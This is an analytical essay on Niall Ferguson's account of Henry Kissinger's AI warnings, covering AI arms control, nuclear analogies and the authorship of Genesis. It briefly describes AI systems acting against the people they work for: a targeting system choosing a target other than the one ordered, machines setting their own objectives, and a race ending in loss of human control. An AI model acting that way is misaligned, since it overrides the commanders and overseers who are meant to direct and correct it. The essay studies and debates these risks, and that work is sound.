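# Niall Ferguson on Henry Kissinger's late-life warnings about artificial intelligence

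## What Kissinger warned about and what he proposed

Henry Kissinger (1923–2023) was an American diplomat and historian who served Presidents Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford as national security adviser from 1969 to 1975 and as secretary of state from 1973 to 1977. He negotiated the SALT treaty of 1972, the first in a series of agreements that capped the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. He also helped lead détente, the easing of US–Soviet tension in the 1970s through negotiation while the rivalry continued. From 2018 until his death in November 2023, he warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could weaken both human reasoning and the nuclear balance, and he urged the United States and China to negotiate limits on it.

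Niall Ferguson, a British historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, is Kissinger's authorized biographer. His first volume came out in 2015. According to his website, he is still writing the second, which runs from 1969 to Kissinger's death. Ferguson wrote a column for Bloomberg Opinion until 2024, then moved to The Free Press. In 2026 he based his own case for AI arms control on Kissinger's warnings. Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on the weapons they build, test, deploy or spread. Kissinger wrote all but one of his major pieces on AI with co-authors, so working out what he himself thought takes some care.

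### From a conference talk to a campaign

By his own account, Kissinger came to the subject of AI by accident. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 essay for The Atlantic, he recalled nearly skipping a session on AI at a conference on transatlantic issues. The speaker described a program that would soon challenge the world's best players of Go, a board game more complex than chess. The speaker said that nobody could have programmed the skill in advance, and that the machine had played innumerable games against itself and learned from its mistakes. The conference was Bilderberg, a private annual gathering of politicians, executives and academics. In December 2021, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology*, Kissinger said that Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, was standing at the door and urged him to go back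 in.

The evidence fits 2015 better as the date of the talk, although TIME's *Henry Kissinger's Last Crusade* (2021) puts it in 2016 and later articles have repeated that year. Kissinger's 2018 essay places it three years earlier. DW reported that the organizers had listed AI as a topic for the June 2015 meeting, and Digital Journal's *Never mind the G7 or Davos, it's Bilderberg time* named both Kissinger and Schmidt among that year's guests. The program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, so the challenge was already over by that year's meeting.

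Kissinger said he was "totally ignorant" of the field when he started. Schmidt set up seminars of four or five people every three or four weeks. Later he and Kissinger brought in Daniel Huttenlocher, the dean of MIT's college of computing, and the three met every Sunday afternoon for a year to write a book.

Kissinger wrote most of his published work on AI with members of this circle. After the 2018 essay, he worked with Schmidt and Huttenlocher on *The Metamorphosis* (The Atlantic, August 2019), the book *The Age of AI* (2021) and *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (The Wall Street Journal, February 2023). In autumn 2023, he and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in Foreign Affairs. His last book, *Genesis*, written with Schmidt and the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, appeared in November 2024, a year after his death,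 with a foreword by Ferguson. Schmidt recalled in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI* (2025) that the three had felt "fundamentally optimistic" about the technology's promise while writing the book.

### The argument about knowledge

Kissinger and his co-authors start with AlphaZero, a chess-playing program that Google DeepMind introduced in late 2017. It was given only the rules of chess, with no past games or advice from grandmasters. It played against itself, and the training procedure gradually adjusted the program's internal numbers to favour choices that led to wins. In less than 24 hours it was stronger than any human and any earlier chess program. DeepMind researchers Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *AlphaZero* that chess players saw in its games an "unconventional" style unlike that of any previous engine.

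Kissinger was interested in the fact that nobody could explain the reasoning behind the program's strategy, even though the engineers knew how they had trained it and could see that it won. With AI, he told TIME, you reach "a conclusion which is correct. But you don't know why." He was imprecise about the details, giving the training time as four hours, or maybe twenty-four, and once calling the program Deep Think, but these slips do not affect his point.

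A second example was halicin, a new antibiotic that MIT researchers announced in 2020 and that appears to work well. They had built one network to propose antibiotic compounds and another to grade them by how much they differed from existing drugs. When Schmidt told this story as good news at the Council on Foreign Relations, Kissinger interrupted to add that the researchers knew the drug worked but did not know why.

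People then come to rely on such results because the results are good and arrive quickly. The three authors thought that ChatGPT would speed this up. It answers within seconds, in fluent prose and without citing sources, and they expected readers to trust it too much. Psychologists already knew this tendency from much simpler programs and called it automation bias. As a test, the three authors asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts on technology. One title was real but had the wrong date, and ChatGPT had made up the other five. They also raised the question of when doctors would stop feeling comfortable questioning the software that reads their scans.

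The last step gave the 2018 essay its title. Since the Enlightenment, people have trusted scientific findings because others could retrace the steps, which the three authors called "testable and teachable" in The Wall Street Journal. A machine gives an answer without steps that people can retrace. Someone who accepts it because earlier answers turned out well is deferring to an authority whose reasons they can't examine. The three authors compared this to mass obedience to 20th-century ideologies, and suggested that a third way of knowing might emerge beside reason and faith. In 2021, Kissinger described his own "deepest concern" more modestly. Much of human achievement, he said, came from people who grappled with a problem for years and tried alternatives that looked improbable, and instant answers would tempt them to stop.

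Two of the worries in Kissinger's 2018 essay would remain even if people understood how the machines worked. The first is that a machine may misinterpret its instructions because it lacks context. His example was Tay, a chatbot designed for friendly conversation that produced racist abuse instead. He feared that small deviations like this could grow into catastrophic ones over time. The second is that AI may change what people value even when it does exactly as they ask. Go players had sought to learn something from the game that they could apply elsewhere in life, whereas the program's only purpose was to win.

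The chess example supports the beginning of this argument better than its end, because relying on a result that people can test is not blind obedience. Anyone can see who won a game of chess, and a laboratory can check whether a compound kills bacteria. Doctors reasonably prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out its mechanism. *The Metamorphosis* itself reports that chess experts were studying AlphaZero's moves in the hope of using them. The argument is much stronger where no safe test exists, as with a machine's advice in a diplomatic crisis or its plan for a war.

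### The argument about security

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening harm that would far outweigh any benefit the attacker could expect. It requires the means to retaliate and an adversary who believes the threat. In the Cold War it took the form of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Both deterrence and arms control depend on each government's estimates of what the other has and how it will behave. Kissinger and his co-authors thought that AI would make those estimates unreliable.

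The logic of an AI system that flies an aircraft or picks targets "may be inscrutable to an adversary", according to the book, as quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Could be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*. Signals and feints that would work on a human commander may have no effect on it. The side that owns the weapon may not know how powerful it is either, because the system changes as it learns and no one has tried such weapons against each other on a large scale. Kissinger described to TIME a case in which a commander orders a strike on one target but the system rates a different target as a better match for the criteria. He told CBS in May 2023 that in earlier arms races "you could develop plausible theories about how you might prevail" (Bove, 2023, *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers*), but he saw no such theories for AI.

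Secrecy makes this worse. Kissinger and his two co-authors pointed out in The Atlantic that a new tactic found through simulation is valuable because the adversary doesn't know about it. Arms control requires disclosure, so a government that negotiated would have to reveal the advantage it was bargaining over. Each side therefore has reason to hide what it has, and a government facing a weapon of unknown power may be tempted to strike first. Kissinger also saw that warning an adversary about a danger during talks may teach it something it has not yet developed.

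The remaining problem is that an attack run by machines may unfold faster than people can analyse it. This gives each side an incentive to automate its response, and an automated response can act on a judgment that no human would have made. Kissinger compared this with the summer of 1914, when the powers had planned their mobilizations so tightly that none could stop without putting itself at a disadvantage. By May 2023 he was applying the comparison to US–China relations as a whole. Fortune (2023) quoted him as calling them a "classic pre-World War I situation", with little room for concession on either side.

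The book proposes that the leaders of rival states talk regularly, compare their doctrines and review the fail-safes on their nuclear forces. Noema's *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* set out these proposals when the book appeared. Schmidt stressed above all that no computer should be able to start a war based on its own warning.

### Kissinger's voice and his co-authors'

Marc Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, thought that the collaboration had weakened Kissinger's message. In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo’s Telescope*, a review for Issues in Science and Technology, he quoted Kissinger's 2018 warning that AI would make mistakes faster than humans, and on a larger scale, and wrote that the sentiment was "nowhere to be found" in *The Age of AI*. He found technological determinism instead, the assumption that AI will advance in one particular form whatever anyone decides.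 *The Age of AI* says that failing to use an AI that outperforms people may come to look "perverse or even negligent", and that those who oppose its development merely cede the future to braver people. Rotenberg objected that governments were then choosing otherwise and writing rules that would require AI systems to be transparent and accountable.

Comparing the texts strengthens his case. In 2018 Kissinger, writing alone, argued that AI is unstable because it "establishes its own objectives." In a 2019 essay, he, Schmidt and Huttenlocher wrote that AI has no independently developed intent or goals. The line about ceding the future also comes from that essay, in which the three men admitted that they differed in how optimistic they were.

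But some of the determinism was Kissinger's own. In 2021 he told TIME that he did not know whether the world would be better off without AI, but that no one could now eliminate it and he opposed trying. The book's pages on war are not mild either. Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist, called it a "fascinating new book" in a review for Project Syndicate and took from it a warning that AI would challenge the primacy of human reason. Glenn (2023), in *Book Review*, for the US Army War College, wrote that readers who knew the field would find little new, but thought the national security implications worth their time.

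### From a warning to a program

Over the following two years Kissinger's emphasis moved from philosophy to diplomacy. On 16 November 2022 he told a forum at Washington National Cathedral by video that without limits among the leading powers "it is simply a mad race for some catastrophe", Ignatius reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*. Kissinger said that nuclear weapons could not start themselves based on their own perception of danger. He suggested that President Joe Biden might tell the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that the two of them could destroy the world by their decisions on AI-driven warfare, that neither could gain a unilateral advantage, and that they should begin by agreeing not to fight a high-tech war against each other. Each country could then set up a small institution to inform its leader of the dangers, and the two institutions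 might keep in touch about how to reduce them.

The fullest version came in the article with Allison, which begins with a failed plan to control nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States offered to hand its atomic weapons to a United Nations authority that would be the only body in the world to possess them, but the Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the plan. Three years later the Soviet Union had its own bomb. At their peak the two arsenals held more than 60,000 weapons.

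What worked instead was a set of narrower bargains, each of which rested on a danger that both sides faced:

- Neither wanted other states to have the bomb. They built the non-proliferation regime, the treaties and inspections meant to keep a weapon from spreading to more states. Its centrepiece is a treaty of 1968 under which 186 countries have pledged not to build nuclear arsenals, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today.
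- Neither wanted terrorists or rogue officers to get hold of a weapon, including one of the other side's. They secured their own arsenals and talked to each other about how they did it.
- Neither wanted fallout on its own population, so they banned tests in the atmosphere.
- Neither wanted a crisis in which striking first looked like the safer choice. In 1972 they agreed to limit missile defences, and from that year on further treaties restrained and later reduced the numbers of missiles.

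Mutual assured destruction pushed both governments towards restraint. In 1962, American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. But Kissinger and Allison note that the rivals had found some shared interests before mutual assured destruction took hold, while each was still trying to win the race. This matters for AI because no equally clear threat of mutual destruction yet restrains the two sides.

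They then name three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. The first is that governments built the bomb, whereas fiercely competing private companies are building AI and will give too little weight to the national interest when they trade risk against reward. The second is that nuclear weapons are physical objects that need large plants to produce, so each side could count the other's. AI is digital, and outsiders can hardly observe its development or deployment, which makes it harder for each party to verify that the other is keeping an agreement. The third is pace. Arms control took decades, but Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints on AI in place before states built it into their security systems and before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts expected within five years. On this last point, Kissinger returned to the language of his 2018 essay.

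The article rejects three proposals current in 2023: Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global body to control it. It argues that all three repeat nuclear-era ideas that failed because they asked leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. It adds that no great power has ever given up a new technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. Even Britain and France, which had American protection, built their own nuclear weapons.

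That claim is a little too strong. In 1969 Nixon, with Kissinger as his national security adviser, renounced offensive biological weapons, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran a large program. A great power has therefore given up a dangerous weapon during a rivalry, though its rival's conduct shows why others hesitate to do the same.

The proposals begin with domestic measures. Every company able to train advanced models would set up a group to study the human and geopolitical effects of its work. The president and Congress would appoint a national commission of nonpartisan former leaders from business, Congress, the military and intelligence to propose mandatory safeguards. These would include continuous assessment of the computing capacity needed to train such models and stress tests for extreme risks before each release. The commission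 would be modeled on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired and which reported in 2021. Kissinger had wanted a presidential commission since 2018, though he originally envisioned a group of eminent thinkers who would help develop a national vision.

Abroad, Kissinger proposed starting with a private conversation between Biden and Xi, perhaps around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he personally judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting the danger. An advisory group of American and Chinese scientists and other experts would prepare the next round. Such talks between well-placed private experts, whom their governments have not formally appointed, are called Track II diplomacy. Formal negotiations would follow, at first among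 the countries with advanced AI programs, aimed at an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

This is mostly a plan to start talks. Kissinger and Allison name no capability that the two countries should forgo and no way to check that either had done so, although they had just explained why checking would be hard. Computing capacity is the one thing on their list that an inspector might count, and they mention it only as something for America to regulate. Their proposed agency also seems inconsistent with their dismissal of Marcus's global body. A state gives up less to an inspectorate than to an authority that owns or controls the technology, and they may have had this distinction in mind, but they do not state it.

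The plan also required China's participation. When asked in 2021 whether the Chinese leadership was open to such a dialogue, Kissinger answered, "I don't know." Ignatius noted that Beijing had long resisted nuclear arms control, and that American officials expected it to keep resisting until it reached parity with the United States and Russia. Kissinger travelled to Beijing in July 2023 and met Xi, but he and Allison do not cite the trip. They base their confidence on discussions with unnamed "key scientists in both governments". Biden and Xi met near San Francisco that November, two weeks before Kissinger died.

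## How Ferguson explains Kissinger's concern

Kissinger had just turned 95 when he published his first essay on AI in June 2018, four years before ChatGPT made the subject popular. Ferguson thought it entirely natural that Kissinger took a position on AI, though many people wondered why he did, and explained his view in the foreword to *Genesis*, the posthumous book by Kissinger and colleagues. Kissinger had first become famous in 1957 with *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, a study of another new technology. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, praised the book's command of the facts. This account of Ferguson's explanation draws on the foreword, dated July 2024, and a working paper of June 2026, not on his 2021 review of *The Age of AI*.

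Ferguson also traces Kissinger's concern to the Second World War. As a soldier, Kissinger saw what modern weapons could do, and he knew what Nazi science had meant for Europe's Jews. Ferguson believes Kissinger spent his life trying to prevent a third world war and did not deserve his reputation as a warmonger.

Ferguson's explanation is compatible with Kissinger's own story of coming across AI by accident at a conference, since he may still have had old reasons for staying with the subject for eight years. But a long-standing interest in technology would explain only why he paid attention. His nuclear work explains his conclusions only if it shaped his thinking about AI.

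### The book that made his name

Kissinger estimated what a ten-megaton bomb would do to New York. From his figures, Ferguson gives the results of an all-out Soviet attack on the fifty largest American cities:

- 15 to 20 million people would die at once.
- 20 to 25 million more would suffer serious injuries.
- 5 to 10 million would die sooner or later from radioactive fallout.
- 7 to 10 million would live with lasting illness.

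That comes to between 47 and 65 million people, in a country of about 170 million. The United States could still have done the same to the Soviet Union afterwards, so Kissinger wrote in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* that in an all-out war "both contenders must lose."

President Eisenhower's policy of massive retaliation threatened a full nuclear attack in response to major Communist aggression. Kissinger argued that Moscow had little reason to believe the threat if carrying it out meant national suicide. The Soviet Union could advance in steps too small to justify a world war, and Washington would have to choose "between Armageddon and defeat without war."

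Kissinger's answer was limited nuclear war, in which a country might use nuclear weapons for restricted aims without starting an all-out war. It would seek a specific political result that the enemy could understand and accept. Small, mobile units would fight with lower-yield weapons, and each side might agree to spare the other's strategic air bases and larger towns. Diplomats would keep talking and offering terms throughout. Both sides would keep the forces for all-out war, and fear of those forces was supposed to keep the war limited. Kissinger saw that the winning side would feel this fear most, because its opponent would be closest to desperation.

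Kissinger had little faith in disarmament at the time. He thought that smaller stockpiles would push each side towards its most destructive bombs, and that the inspection schemes then being proposed would hardly reduce the danger of surprise attack. He wanted negotiators to work on rules for limiting a war instead.

### The objections and the retreat

Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of power politics, admired how Kissinger tied military force to political aims. But he thought a limited nuclear war would require two unlikely conditions, as Gyamba (2026) recounts in *How Henry A. Kissinger’s Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy Moved Away*: the armies would have to fight in large, thinly populated spaces, and the leaders on both sides would have to show unfailing skill and self-restraint. Central Europe, where NATO most feared a war, did not meet the first condition. Jonathan Kirshner, reviewing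 Ferguson's biography for Boston Review, added that the doctrine would have put the world on a hair trigger, because Kissinger saw great advantages in using nuclear weapons first and his opponent would have seen them too.

Ferguson names Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, among those who doubted that anyone could stop the escalation, but Schelling's position was more qualified. According to Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Schelling thought that using battlefield nuclear weapons in a war over Berlin would either bring a pause or "blow up into general war." The Heritage Foundation (2025) also quotes him as saying that a small nuclear war would "certainly not inevitably" become an intercontinental one. The gamble he described is still damaging to Kissinger's doctrine, which needed leaders who could be fairly confident of keeping control.

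By 1960 Kissinger had largely retreated from his support for limited nuclear war. He still thought that a limited war might require nuclear weapons, but he now wanted stronger conventional forces so that the West would depend on them less. The Spectator (1961) reported two of his reasons. Allies, armed services and individual officers could not agree on how to use tactical nuclear weapons, so nobody could control their use in a war. Arms control talks were also strengthening the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons, which made any nuclear use harder to present as limited.

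He did not move steadily in that direction. Days after taking office in January 1969, he and Nixon received their first briefing on the American nuclear war plan and found its options unusable in a crisis. They wanted threats that an enemy might believe, according to the National Security Archive. Kissinger had raised the same problem in 1957. He did not join a bipartisan call for a world without nuclear weapons until 2007.

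### Ferguson's defence

Ferguson answers the critics by citing what governments did. Both superpowers built battlefield nuclear weapons, and their planners acted as though limited nuclear war were possible. Such weapons still exist, and Russia has repeatedly threatened to use them since its invasion of Ukraine stalled. Ferguson concludes in the foreword that the young Kissinger was closer to the truth than he himself realized. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, makes the narrower claim that academic theorists never accepted the doctrine, but "in practice it became integral to NATO's plans" for defending Europe. Kirshner points out that Ferguson had conceded in his 2015 biography that Kissinger's book "fails to convince."

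The practice he describes is real, but it doesn't prove the critics wrong. They doubted that a nuclear war would stay limited once begun, and there has been no such war to test their view. Armies can deploy a weapon because the threat is useful, or because the other side has it, without a good theory of how to stop once they use it. NATO was planning for battlefield nuclear weapons before Kissinger published, and his book discusses Carte Blanche, an exercise in which NATO rehearsed their use. From 1961 onwards, successive American administrations tried to reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons, according to the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Nuclear-Conventional Firebreaks* (2013).

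Ferguson's evidence does support a more worrying point, that governments may build their defences around a new weapon long before anyone knows how to control its use. This point applies to AI better than the doctrine does.

Gyamba also connects the 1957 book with Kissinger's 2023 article on AI arms control, arguing that in both Kissinger saw a technology that had advanced faster than strategy. I see no reason to doubt the resemblance, but the two works propose very different remedies.

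Kissinger, who in 1957 had wanted to make a feared weapon usable, wanted governments to hold one back in 2023. He proposed an agency comparable to the nuclear inspectorate, although he had once doubted that inspection would achieve much. His years of bargaining with Moscow explain that proposal better than the book does, but Ferguson hardly mentions them in the foreword.

### The 1968 paper on computers

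Ferguson's other early evidence is a forgotten paper that Kissinger wrote in January 1968 for his patron Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York. Kissinger feared that senior officials received too much information and could not cope with it in a crisis. He wanted them to receive regular briefings on likely trouble spots, including places that nobody yet ranked as urgent. He also wanted them to have a set of options for each foreseeable crisis, with the probable consequences at home and abroad.

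He thought computers could do much of this work. The paper describes in some detail magnetic tape, processors that worked in billionths of a second, systems that let many people around the world share one machine, and the prospect of colour screens. After his first year as national security adviser, Kissinger tried to get such a computer for his own use. The CIA refused, and Ferguson suspects this was because Kissinger was already giving the agency enough work without one.

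The paper is good evidence that Kissinger thought about computers fifty years before his Atlantic essay, but weaker evidence for an early version of his warnings, because in 1968 he was hopeful. He expected computers to organize the facts while officials still weighed the options. He later feared that computers would weigh the options too, in a way officials could not follow.

### Who wrote the warnings in *Genesis*

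Ferguson distinguishes Kissinger's contribution to *Genesis* from Schmidt and Mundie's. He describes Schmidt and Mundie as technologists whose optimism shows throughout. They look forward to "Homo technicus", a human living in symbiosis with machines, and to an abundance from AI that could free people from drudgery and class conflict. He attributes the book's recurring warnings to Kissinger, including the warning that human survival is at stake. He links these warnings to the 2018 essay, and he thinks the conclusion is unmistakably Kissinger's. It predicts that fearful countries will slow their own work and sabotage that of others, while confident ones will hide what they have and speed up in secret.

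Some evidence supports Ferguson. Kissinger's solo 2018 essay was pessimistic, he and his co-authors acknowledged in 2019 that they were not equally optimistic, and he was the one who qualified Schmidt's good news about halicin.

But Schmidt has said that Kissinger led the writing and editing of *Genesis* and finished the last chapter a week before he died, according to EDRM's *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book* (2025). If so, Kissinger approved the hopeful passages too. Schmidt has also given many warnings himself, particularly about computers that could start a war. The style of the conclusion proves little about who wrote it, because Schmidt and Mundie say in their tribute to Kissinger that they finished the project at his request and tried to preserve his tone. The title page of *Genesis* credits a fourth contributor, Eleanor Runde.

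Ferguson cites no drafts or letters that would show who wrote what. His division of the writing is a reasonable guess about temperament, so it is risky to quote any particular sentence of the book as Kissinger's alone.

### Six ways the race might end

Ferguson was struck most by the part of *Genesis* about an AI arms race. *Genesis* predicts "a security dilemma of existential nature" before the arrival of the first superintelligence, an AI more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. In a security dilemma, one side's steps to protect itself make the other side less safe, so both arm. The reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor (2024) was suspicious of the passage because it seems to assume that superintelligence will arrive on an identifiable day.

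Ferguson takes six possible outcomes from the book and finds none of them attractive:

1. Many competitors, each afraid of the others, race until humanity loses control.
2. One winner dominates everyone else, without the checks and balances that have traditionally left others some minimum of security.
3. Several superior AIs emerge instead of a single supreme one.
4. The companies that own and develop AI gain overwhelming social, economic, military and political power.
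5. AI has its widest and most lasting influence through religious structures rather than national ones.
6. Uncontrolled open-source release gives small groups or tribes AI that is inferior to the best but still powerful.

These scenarios have no probabilities attached, and several could happen together. They also call for different remedies. An agreement between Washington and Beijing might slow a race that could lead to loss of control or domination by one state. It would do little to limit the power of companies unless each government also restrained its own companies, and it would not stop small groups from using models that anyone can already download.

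### Warheads and reactors

Ferguson expects technologists to answer these concerns by pointing to AI's benefits, especially in medicine. He accepts the benefits, and thinks AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was a greater breakthrough than ChatGPT. But he points out that the 20th century also had antibiotics and new vaccines, and still had two world wars and the Holocaust.

His main example is nuclear fission. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in Berlin in 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Robert Frisch explained it the following year. Physicists soon understood that a chain reaction might drive either a bomb or a power plant. By Ferguson's count, the bomb took little more than five years, but the first nuclear power station did not open until 1951. In his 2026 paper, Ferguson compares the world's roughly 12,300 warheads today with its 436 working reactors, a ratio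 of about 28 to one. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from 15.5 percent in 1996 to 8.6 percent in 2022, partly, he argues, because politicians overreacted to a few accidents. He grants that AI and fission differ in many ways, but argues that nobody should assume people will choose the constructive use.

The dates make his argument look slightly stronger than it is. The first bomb test, in July 1945, came about six and a half years after the discovery of nuclear fission. Scientists had run a reactor in Chicago by 1942, and the wartime program used reactors to make plutonium for bombs. Generating electricity from reactors came late, which does fit his view that war set the priorities.

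The count is harder to defend, since a warhead and a reactor are not comparable units. A warhead can sit in storage for decades, while a single large reactor can supply a city. The comparison looks very different if it is based on how people have used fission since 1945. Reactors have generated a substantial share of the world's electricity, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war. Warheads have still done harm through fallout from nearly 500 atmospheric tests, and one large war could do more harm than reactors have done good. In his Nobel Prize speech (2005), Schelling treated the long record of non-use as an inhibition that governments had to preserve, and asked how much of it was due to luck.

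Governments rushed to build nuclear weapons but later got rid of most of them, with the help of treaties. The Hoover Institution notes that the number of warheads fell to roughly a quarter of its 1980s level over three decades, although Ferguson says it is now rising as China builds more.

Fission is also only one technology, and an unusual one because it appeared on the eve of a world war. Electricity or antibiotics would suggest a more encouraging pattern. Companies sold AI to the public early, so its civilian uses were not delayed until after the military ones, as nuclear power was. Ferguson's example shows that good uses aren't guaranteed, but it doesn't help estimate how likely bad ones are.

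## Ferguson's own view of the danger, 2023 to 2026

Ferguson published *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them* as a Bloomberg Opinion column in April 2023, more than a year before he wrote the foreword to *Genesis*. It begins with the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction in Time that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. Kissinger and Allison would soon reject Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI.

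Ferguson took this seriously but thought neither proposed remedy would work. Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide halt, while Musk and more than 15,000 others had requested a six-month pause in an open letter. Governments knew early on that nuclear and biological weapons could kill on a vast scale, yet controlling them took far longer than six months and only partly succeeded. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American offer of 1946, and later broke the treaty against biological weapons. Ferguson thought a total freeze on AI had about the same chance as the Baruch Plan. Another obstacle, in his view, was that companies, not governments, were doing most of the work. In 2022 private investment in AI came to $92 billion, and companies produced 32 significant machine-learning models while universities produced three.

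He then asked whether AI should be compared to the bomb at all, and looked for alternatives in science fiction. In *The Terminator*, a defence computer called Skynet attacks humanity with nuclear weapons. In a novella by Ted Chiang, AIs are helpless digital pets, and the moral danger is that people will exploit them. Ferguson thought that Yudkowsky's critics wanted AI to be like the pets. He had no money in the industry himself, and he distrusted them because they seemed to have so much. But he also cited an objection from the economist Tyler Cowen that holds regardless of a critic's financial interests. Cowen argued that a six-month pause on social media in 2006 would have taught people little about its harms, and that Chinese companies might not join a pause on AI.

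### The aliens

Ferguson called large language models an "inhuman intelligence" that people have trained to sound human. He accepted the scientist Stephen Wolfram's account of ChatGPT, in which the program repeatedly picks a reasonable next word based on the text so far and what people have written on billions of web pages. Ferguson feared that, even without robots, such a program would imitate people well enough to drive individuals insane and societies into civil war. He cited a Belgian father of two who killed himself after talking to a chatbot for weeks about climate change. He also expected faked videos and recordings to flood the 2024 American election.

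Ferguson compared AI to the alien invaders in Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, but said that people were now building the aliens themselves. In the novel, every civilization wants above all to survive, and all keep growing in a universe with a fixed amount of matter. None can be sure that another is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful. A weaker civilization may also leap ahead in technology without warning, so each is safest if it destroys any other it discovers.

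The novel doesn't fit Ferguson's argument very well. Liu's logic assumes two sides that each want to survive, and Ferguson says in the same column that the danger is more people using models like GPT-5 against each other than GPT-5 "deciding" to kill people. The logic describes two rival governments better than a chatbot and its users.

Kissinger had used a similar image in 2018, when he compared humanity to the Incas facing a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. Both men thought AI reasoned in ways foreign to people, and both drew on the history of arms races. But Kissinger worried that people would defer to answers whose reasoning they could not follow, while Ferguson worried that they would believe lies. Making AI explain itself would help with Kissinger's problem but do little about Ferguson's, because a faked recording of a candidate contains no obscure reasoning to explain.

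The 2024 election did not bring the collective madness that Ferguson had predicted, though there were fakes, including a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary. The mechanism he described may still be real, but he was wrong about how soon it would do that much damage.

### A quieter period, and an attack on Harari

For the next two years Ferguson sounded less alarmed. The Spectator titled an interview with him *Why AI won’t kill you and what Sam Altman got wrong*, although the summary included his view that people should take the doomsayers seriously. Ferguson's *Is AI Smart Enough to Answer These 6 Questions?* (2024) opens with a novelist's term for AI, "pseudo-intelligence", which is much less frightening than "inhuman intelligence".

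By June 2025 education was his main concern. In an interview for the Hoover Institution (2025), he said that the internet and AI were creating a "nuclear winter" for learning. He said students were handing their reading, thinking and writing to ChatGPT, and a generation was losing the ability to do these things. Instead of a ban, he proposed a "cloister" at the University of Austin, which he helped found. Students would spend seven hours a day with only books, pens and paper, and then learn to use AI well. His concern about learning is the closest he came to Kissinger's fear that instant answers would tempt people to stop struggling with hard problems.

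Three months earlier, in *The Doom Nexus* (2025), Ferguson had attacked the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari for alarmism. The essay reviews Harari's *Nexus*, a book on information networks and AI. Ferguson called Harari a prophet of the End Times and his scholarship shallow. He wrote that Harari's earlier book *Sapiens* had sold 25 million copies more because of its doom-mongering than its history, and that its successor was much the same book, with information technology replacing climate change as the cause of humanity's end.

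The complaint about scholarship is consistent with Ferguson's warnings, since a reviewer can think a book badly researched and still share its fears. The complaint about doom-mongering is harder to reconcile with them, because he published a book called *Doom* in 2021 and warned in 2023 that humanity might tear itself apart. Harari's fears are also close to Ferguson's. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) quotes Harari as saying that fascism is not the worst case because "fascism is still human", which is very similar to Ferguson's "inhuman intelligence".

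Harari is in some ways the less fatalistic of the two. DoNews' *赫拉利：人类不必赢过AI，但知道去哪需要智慧* (2026) reports a conversation in which he said AI could surpass people without ruling them. He saw the danger as people handing over important decisions for the sake of efficiency, competition and convenience. He thought the greatest danger was the belief that nobody could change AI's direction any more.

### The return of the bomb

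In 2023 Ferguson doubted the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons and compared AI to aliens instead. His working paper of June 2026 uses both comparisons. It calls the comparison with fission imperfect but bases its policy on it. It ends by warning that humanity is in "grave danger of destruction at the hands of an alien intelligence". Ferguson writes that this danger was the great preoccupation of Kissinger's last years. However, the alien comparison comes from Ferguson's own 2023 column, and Kissinger wrote at least as much about knowledge and about war between states.

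Adam Tooze, an economic historian, distrusts such comparisons because they tend to reassure people. Tooze's *Against historic normalization* (2026) points out that people who invoke the nuclear arms race already know that governments managed it and the West won the Cold War. This is a fair criticism of Ferguson's hope that today's rivalry, like that of the 1960s, will lead to détente, but it is less fair to his warnings, in which he dwells on how close the world came to war over Cuba in 1962.

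### Workers and horses

In the June paper, Ferguson also asks whether people are now in the position of horses a century ago, an idea he takes from a 2023 paper by the historian Matthew Lowenstein. The number of horses in Britain grew during the first century of industry, from about 1.3 million in 1811 to 3.3 million in 1911. Then engines took over their work, and by 1965 only 21,000 were still in use on British farms. American farm horses fell from about 20 million in the 1910s to 1.6 million in 1974. The United States has roughly 7 million horses today, which Ferguson attributes to people's fondness for riding.

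Lowenstein argues that a more intelligent species treats less intelligent ones well for as long as it needs them. Horses that outlived their usefulness survived through human kindness. A superintelligence might not be as kind to people, because nobody knows how to make one reliably value them. It would also find more profitable uses for land and energy than people do, so it would give up more by keeping humans alive than people give up by keeping horses.

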